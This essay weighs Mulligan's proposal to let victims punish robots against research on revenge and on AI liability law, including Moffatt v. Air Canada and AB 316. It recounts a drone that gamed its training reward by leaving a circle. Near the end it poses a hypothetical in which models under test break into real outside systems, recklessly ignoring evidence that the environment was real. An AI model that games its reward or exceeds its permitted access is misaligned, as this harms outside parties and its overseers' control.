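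Not everyone wants to explain, however. In an earlier survey by Molnar and colleagues, 23 percent of the people who would have taken the whole bonus preferred to send no message. One of them wrote that the partner did not deserve an explanation. The main experiment measured what people chose, not how they felt afterwards, so it shows that people value the offender's understanding but not that it makes them feel better.

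### Whether a court can stand in for the robot

A robot does not acknowledge wrongdoing, so Mulligan proposes that an authority or members of the public recognise the wrong instead. Gollwitzer's experiments do not test this, because the recognition in them always came from the offender. Mulligan supports her proposal with research on courts.

Mulligan's source for the benefits of telling one's own story in court is Pam Mueller's *Victimhood & Agency* (2017). Mueller is more cautious in her summary, writing of victims that participation "may benefit them psychologically". The article's three new studies are about the costs of participation, and Mueller found that active victims receive less money and more of the blame. This evidence is about taking part in a case, and it does not show whether a judge's recognition can replace an offender's.

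*The Puzzle of Delegated Revenge* (2007), by the law professor Kenworthey Bilz, tries to explain why people are usually content to let the state punish for them. Bilz argues that crime lowers victims' social standing and self-worth, and that official punishment restores them, which is nearly Mulligan's idea of satisfaction. After a Virginia court sentenced one of the two Washington-area snipers of 2002 to death and the other to life in prison, prosecutors elsewhere still wanted their own expensive trials. Bilz thinks their communities wanted public recognition of their own dead. The prosecutors' ambition would also explain this, but Bilz replies that voters would not reward a costly trial unless they valued it.

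Bilz admits that nobody had shown experimentally that victims are satisfied only when the offender suffers explicitly for the wrong against them. The nearest evidence is a 1978 experiment in which an actor insulted each participant. The experimenter then scolded the actor for the insult, for arriving late, or not at all. Later, the participants could give the actor electric shocks for mistakes in a learning task. They were less aggressive if the actor had been scolded for the insult, but the scolding for lateness made no significant difference.

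An authority's words had apparently partly substituted for revenge. But the actor heard those words and could presumably understand them, so the experiment does not separate the effect of official recognition from that of the offender's understanding.

Bilz cites the case of Sharon Sellitto, whose brother Paul Cosner disappeared in San Francisco in 1984. Fifteen years later, a jury convicted Charles Ng of eleven murders but could not agree on whether he had killed Cosner. Sellitto had attended every day of the four-month trial, and the result outraged her, even though Ng was going to death row anyway. When prosecutors decided not to retry him, she applied for her brother's death certificate. A judge issued a one-page handwritten order finding that Ng and an accomplice, Leonard Lake, had murdered Cosner, and Sellitto said that it "makes all the difference to me".

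Sellitto's story is the best support for Mulligan's substitution. Lake had swallowed cyanide after his arrest, so he could no more understand the order than a robot could, and Sellitto's relief came from the judge's words rather than from anything Ng said. But this is a single case, and she knew that people had murdered her brother. An official finding that a robot broke somebody's windows may not mean as much. Her story also weakens the case for punishment, because the order added nothing to Ng's sentence.

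None of this work tests the substitution, though a test would not be hard to design. Researchers could repeat Gollwitzer's third experiment with a partner the students know is a machine, and have an official, rather than the partner, acknowledge the unfairness.

### The baseball bat

More direct evidence about hitting things comes from a 2002 experiment by the psychologist Brad Bushman, which Carlsmith and colleagues describe. Participants received insulting comments from a fellow student on an essay they had written, and could then take out their anger on a punching bag. Afterwards they played a game in which they could blast the student with unpleasant noise. Hitting the bag made them more aggressive. Participants who thought about the student while hitting it were more aggressive than those who thought about the health benefits of the exercise.

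Hitting a punching bag differs from hitting Mulligan's garden robot, because the robot broke the windows and the bag only stands in for the offender. The two are more alike when the victim mostly blames the manufacturer and hits the robot because it is within reach.

A 2001 experiment by Bushman and two other researchers suggests why people do this anyway. Angry participants who believed that venting helps were more aggressive towards the person who had angered them, but not if they thought they had taken a pill that would freeze their mood, so they were apparently trying to feel better. Yet those who punished most severely in the belief that it would help ended up feeling worse. A victim's request to hit a robot with a bat is therefore not good evidence that doing so will help.

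### Sharks and machines

The law might have reason to care that people want revenge, even if it often disappoints them. Mulligan's question is whether people want revenge against something that isn't human.

People may want a little revenge against animals. In *Judging the Goring Ox*, Geoffrey Goodwin and Adam Benforado (2015) asked people how much a shark deserved to die, on a nine-point scale. The average rating was 3.64 for a guilty shark and 1.70 for an innocent one. Both ratings are low, and because they measure what the shark deserves, they are evidence of a desire for retribution rather than revenge.

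Mulligan's evidence on robots comes from research into empathy, including studies of soldiers who grow attached to bomb-disposal robots and of people's reluctance to hurt or switch off a machine. These studies do not measure the desire for revenge, and a person who would hate to hurt a friendly robot might feel little towards one that had hurt them.

Better evidence appeared after Mulligan's essay. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021) asked 3,315 Americans about harm in medicine or war caused by an AI program, a robot or a human. On a four-point scale starting at zero, the wish to punish averaged 1.42 for the machines and 2.41 for the humans. Whether the machine had a body made little difference. People wanted somewhat more punishment for machines that acted entirely on their own than for those under human supervision, which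 fits her emphasis on autonomy.

On average, the same people did not think that the punishment would achieve retribution or deter the machine from doing the same thing again, though they did think that a machine could learn from its mistakes. Lima and colleagues suggest that people may really want machines to reform. Their figures give this little support, because people who thought machines could reform were no keener to punish them. People who expected punishment to achieve retribution or deterrence tended to want more of it.

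These results raise two further problems for Mulligan. Participants also held the machines' makers and users responsible and wanted to punish them. And the participants were reading about harm to strangers, whereas revenge in Mulligan's sense requires a victim. The survey therefore can't show how badly an injured person would want to see the robot punished, or how they would feel afterward.

In an experiment by Richard Ferdig and Punya Mishra (2004), a much smaller injury produced something like revenge. A computer program awarded participants an unfair split of a shared fund, and they gave up some of their own reward so that the computer would get less. *Till I can get my satisfaction*, by Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025), contrasts this spite with the doubts that people expressed to Lima and colleagues. It suggests that people may punish a machine on impulse and reconsider later. Ferdig and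 Mishra's participants eventually recognised that money means nothing to a computer. If people do punish machines on impulse, their wish for revenge might fade before a legal process that takes months is over.

Ungless and colleagues worry about a "satisfaction gap", in which the law punishes an AI system, or a human in its place, but the victims and the public remain unsatisfied. They say there is little research on the public's desire to punish AI. For instance, it is unclear whether people would regard deleting a program as a punishment.

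They have weaker support for their claim that people cannot choose to be satisfied by seeing the developer punished instead of the AI. Their source is Mulligan, who argued for it without an experiment. Lima and colleagues treat it as an open question and propose testing whether punishing a manufacturer reduces people's desire to punish its machine. If it does, many victims may not need revenge on the robot.

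## Whether the old practices fit present AI systems

Mulligan's garden robot resembles a medieval pig in that it has one body and one owner, and its own experiences led it to start breaking windows. Most people now use AI in the form of chatbots and software agents (programs that carry out computer tasks on their own), however, which have no bodies and run in many copies at once. Most of the scholars who object to punishing machines were writing about robots, but some of their objections apply even better to software.

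### What punishing a machine would achieve

Asaro doubted that kicking a robot would serve the usual aims of punishment, and Mulligan replied that it might satisfy the victim. Lemley and Casey (2019), in *Remedies for Robots*, accept that punishing a robot may help the victim but still call it "socially wasteful", comparing it to kicking a puppy that can't understand why someone is hurting it.

"Remedies for Robots", by Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, opens with a drone that engineers were training to fly towards the centre of a circle. It did well at first, but then began turning away near the edge and leaving. The engineers eventually realised that whenever the drone left the circle, they had switched it off and somebody had carried it back inside, so it had learned that leaving was a good way to reach the middle. Switching off a robot to reform it could likewise teach it unwanted behaviour.

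Lemley and Casey also worry about punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss. A self-driving car that weighs the true cost of each possible accident will make worse decisions if its software must also account for extra penalties. Lemley and Casey expect juries to want to punish robots anyway, and would limit juries' power to do so. Mulligan could answer that surrendering a robot adds only that robot's value to the bill, which is a small distortion.

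Mulligan's view is closer to Lemley and Casey's than the puppy example suggests. Lemley has litigated for decades, and he and Casey draw on this experience when they observe that plaintiffs often want things the law isn't prepared to give them, such as a hearing or a message to the defendant. They wonder whether people could direct the urge to punish somewhere more productive than a court but, unlike Mulligan, they don't suggest where.

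Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, consider convicting an AI of a crime when it has caused serious harm and no identifiable criminal is behind it. They think this could deter people and express public condemnation. But they decide against it because it could have serious drawbacks and would require radical changes to the law. They prefer modest changes to the criminal law for humans, perhaps with wider civil liability. One of their proposals, which Ungless and colleagues describe, is to designate a "responsible person" who would answer for an AI's crimes.

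Mulligan can avoid much of this objection because her proposal doesn't need a criminal trial. A legislature could allow the surrender of dangerous robots, much as it allows officials to destroy dangerous dogs, without anyone deciding whether the robot is guilty. But surrender would then condemn the robot about as much as putting down a dog condemns the dog, which may be too little to satisfy the victim.

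### Who escapes the blame

The legal scholar Danaher argues in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) that robots will create a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone but nobody deserves it. People who suffer harm look for a culpable wrongdoer, and robots will cause more harm as they do more. But a robot lacks the mental capacities that blame requires. Its makers may not deserve punishment either, if they neither intended the harm nor recklessly ignored the risk. In a large team, each person's share of any remaining blame is small. Danaher thinks a gap in compensation would be easier to close, because the law could make somebody pay regardless of fault or set up an insurance fund.

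Danaher considers whether people might blame the machine, as the hotel owner Basil Fawlty does in the sitcom *Fawlty Towers* when he thrashes his broken-down car with a branch. He replies that people who did this to robots would be fooling themselves into thinking they had found someone who deserved it. This is a problem for retribution but not for revenge in Mulligan's sense, which doesn't require the target to deserve anything. Mulligan could treat Danaher's retribution gap as a reason to adopt her remedies.

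Danaher's warning about scapegoats is harder for Mulligan to answer. He describes experiments in which people held robots more responsible when the robots had more autonomy or looked more human. A company that wanted to avoid blame could therefore design a robot that people would blame instead.

Joanna Bryson and two co-authors raised a related worry in 2017, after the European Parliament had suggested that some robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. According to Lima and colleagues, they warned that companies could use such a person to avoid liability. A robot with no money would then owe the damages instead of its maker.

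Mulligan doesn't propose this. Her robot remains property, as the sow of Falaise did, and she lets the law collect compensation from the manufacturer. But she also gives manufacturers a useful argument. To win an ordinary negligence suit, a victim has to show that the defendant proximately caused the injury, and Mulligan says the robot was the proximate cause of the broken windows. A court that agreed with her might dismiss the claim against the manufacturer. She does say that the law can make someone pay who wasn't the proximate cause, but unless it actually does so, her proposal could leave victims without compensation.

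### One pig and many copies

The court at Falaise knew which sow to hang. With software, it is unclear whether the legal subject would be one running copy of a program or all of them, as Asaro (2016) points out in *The Liability Problem for Autonomous Artificial Agents*.

Lemley and Casey suggest a robot "death penalty" for machines that do serious harm nobody can otherwise stop, which would mean destroying the code in every robot that runs it. They think it would make no sense to destroy only the robot that did the harm, because the others would still be running the same code, unless the cause was a manufacturing defect in that one machine. They also mention fleets of cars that pool their experience, so that what one car learns can change how all the others drive.

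Mulligan's garden robot would be another exception, since it learned its bad habit alone. The nearest present equivalent may be a software agent that keeps notes about its user and its past tasks. Two copies with different notes can behave differently, and deleting one copy's notes would be much like Mulligan's remedy of erasing a robot's memory. But most of a chatbot's behaviour comes from the underlying model, which all the copies share and which usually doesn't change during use, so if one copy gives a harmful answer, another might well have given the same answer to the same question.

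The rats of Autun are a better precedent for present AI systems than the sow. The church court was dealing with a whole population of rats. It could not have told them apart, and it had none in custody to hand over.

Victims and bystanders may not care which copy of an AI system they attack. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. People in nearby Chandler later threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres, apparently in retaliation, although the vans belonged to a different company. These attacks resemble the vigilantism that Danaher fears if the law ignores people's desire to punish. They also suggest that some of the anger is at the technology or the industry, and giving one victim one robot to punish would do little to relieve that anger.

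### A $20,000 delivery robot

Suppose a delivery robot worth $20,000 knocks someone down and causes $200,000 of injury, for which its owner is liable. Under a Roman-style rule, the owner may surrender the robot instead of paying, and any sensible owner would. The victim then gets a robot worth $20,000, and the other $180,000 goes unpaid.

The cap also weakens the owner's reason to be careful. If better brakes would remove a one-in-ten chance of this accident, they would be worth up to $20,000 to an owner who faced the full bill, but no more than $2,000 to one who could hand over the robot instead.

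Mulligan avoids this result by separating compensation from satisfaction. The owner or an insurer pays the full $200,000 for the injury, and the victim also receives the robot, which brings the total cost to $220,000. This is a large departure from Roman practice, where surrender replaced payment, and it makes her proposal workable.

A court would still have to decide whether to subtract the robot's $20,000 value from the damages. If it did, a victim who then smashed the robot would in effect have paid $20,000 to do it. If it didn't, a victim who sold the robot would make a profit. Not subtracting the value seems better, since the point is to give the victim something beyond compensation, but some people would probably claim to want revenge just to get the money.

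The manufacturer might be liable instead, in which case an innocent owner would lose the robot. The law could require the manufacturer to replace it, but the replacement would probably run the same software, and the victim might encounter it soon afterwards.

Now suppose that a chatbot gives someone dangerous advice about medicines, and the injury again costs $200,000. What the company should surrender is unclear. Making a copy of the model costs little more than the disk that stores it, so under the Roman rule the company could settle the claim for almost nothing. But if the model is secret, a competitor might pay a great deal for that copy. If the company had to give up every copy, it would lose its product, and all its other customers would lose the service, over one injury. If the model's files are already public, the company could not give the model up at all.

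Deleting the copy that gave the advice would achieve even less, because the conversation is over and the company can start another copy immediately. Ungless and colleagues find it unclear how Mulligan's remedies would apply to AI without a body.

Paying the thing's value, as owners did with deodands, doesn't help either, because nobody knows whether the thing is the copy or the model. Ordinary damages still work, as do ways of satisfying a victim that never involved a robot, such as a company's apology or a court's finding. Surrender, the part Mulligan took from early medieval law, doesn't work.

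### The maker behind the machine

A pig's owner could have kept it in a pen, and the court near Chartres fined owners for negligence, but nobody had designed the pig. An AI developer chooses how to train the system, tests it, and can often change it after selling it. Lemley and Casey note that court orders could therefore apply to robots that customers already have, which would make the orders more effective but might be unfair to owners who had no part in the case.

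Mulligan answers that a learning system can do things its makers could not have foreseen. Asaro agrees that this strains the usual legal tests, but points out that the law could hold people liable for introducing the unpredictability. It already does this with wild animals. Someone who keeps a tiger must pay for any harm it does, however careful they were, while the rules for domestic animals are more lenient. Some researchers have suggested dividing AI systems into wild and domesticated ones in the same way. Asaro objects that a system that keeps learning may not stay domesticated.

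The philosopher Henrik Sætra goes further, arguing, in Lima and colleagues' summary, that people who choose to deploy systems they can neither understand nor control are responsible for what happens. On this view the garden robot's maker is to blame after all, because it sold a machine whose behaviour it knew it couldn't predict. That seems a little harsh if the robot breaks a few windows, but less so if it kills someone.

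Courts and legislatures have so far tended to hold the people behind the machine responsible. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger relied on the airline's chatbot, which wrongly said that customers could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. Ungless and colleagues treat the airline's argument as an attempt at "agency laundering", in which a company uses an algorithm to distance itself from something it is responsible for. Bryson and her co-authors had predicted roughly this tactic.

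California has since barred a similar argument. AB 316, enacted in 2025, prevents a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Other defences remain, including causation and foreseeability. The maker of the garden robot could not avoid liability by saying the robot acted on its own, but could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the broken windows. The law therefore doesn't guarantee that Mulligan's victim would be paid.

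AB 316 also doesn't conflict with requiring surrender of the machine in addition to damages, since it limits what defendants can argue and doesn't address what may happen to the machine. But Mulligan's language fits awkwardly with the law, because she wants the public to recognise the robot as the cause of its own actions, and a company in California may not use that description to defend itself.

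### Apologies, pain and shame

Mulligan wrote in 2018 that a robot might be able to recall and describe what it had done. Chatbots now discuss their mistakes fluently and apologise for them. The sow of Falaise could do neither, so the comparison with animals underrates present systems in this respect.

Whether present AI systems understand what they are saying is a separate question. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that future robots will act on internal states like beliefs, desires and values, and will have some ability to revise them. If so, punishment could in principle change a robot's values as well as its habits. Danaher is more doubtful, and cites long-standing arguments that a programmed system can't have the kind of intentions that blame requires.

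Ordinary people may be less strict about attributing knowledge to robots. Ungless and colleagues cite a study by Stuart and Kneer in which participants agreed that a robot knew its action would cause harm, and did not regard this as just a figure of speech. This helps Mulligan's argument, since whether the victim believes the robot understands may matter more than whether it does.

A chatbot's apology, however, does little to ensure that it will behave differently. Unless somebody changes the model or the system saves a note, the next user may get the same bad advice from a copy with no record of the apology. Hanging the sow, by contrast, prevented it from repeating the harm.

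Victims may want revenge less when a machine explains its actions well. In a 2006 experiment by Kim and Hinds, which Danaher describes, people blamed a delivery robot less when it was more transparent about what it was doing.

Mulligan's other premise was that a robot "will experience neither pain nor shame". Many researchers would still say this of every existing system, but others now doubt it. In August 2025 the AI company Anthropic let some of its Claude models end abusive conversations, partly as a precaution in case the models have welfare, though it said it was highly uncertain whether they do.

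Even a small chance that a system can suffer makes it harder to treat the system like Mulligan's rock. A machine that understood its punishment and felt ashamed would probably satisfy its victim best, but people would also have the most reason not to hurt it. Mulligan could recommend only her gentler remedies, but erasing a system's memory may not be gentle if the system has welfare.

### Inspection and retraining

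Mulligan's milder remedy of inspection and retraining doesn't require a body, so it could apply to software. Suppose a company tests its models' hacking skills and tells them they are in a simulation, but a configuration error connects them to the internet and they break into real outside systems. The company investigates and concludes that the models ignored evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

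The people who know these models best describe the conduct as the models' own failing, and they use a word that lawyers use for a guilty state of mind. That may lend some support to Mulligan's argument. But the models could not have reached those systems without a human error, and her garden robot example involves no such error. The case looks more like Darling's example of an escaped tiger, except that the models had some evidence that they were outside the environment they were meant to stay in.

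The company's investigation resembles the inspection that Mulligan proposes. Lemley and Casey warn, however, that retraining a system to "unlearn" something may be impossible, depending on how it learned. They suggest that modifying an earlier version that worked may be better than patching the faulty one. They would also give companies time to make corrections, because a rushed one can create new faults.

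The larger difference is that Mulligan wants the inspection to give the injured party some satisfaction, while a developer has its own reasons to find out why its models misbehave and would presumably investigate even if nobody had complained. If the developer published its findings, the organisations that its models broke into would get some public acknowledgement, but a company's report on its own product is a weak substitute for the authority Mulligan has in mind. A court or regulator could come closer by ordering an outside inspection and letting the affected organisations question the inspectors.
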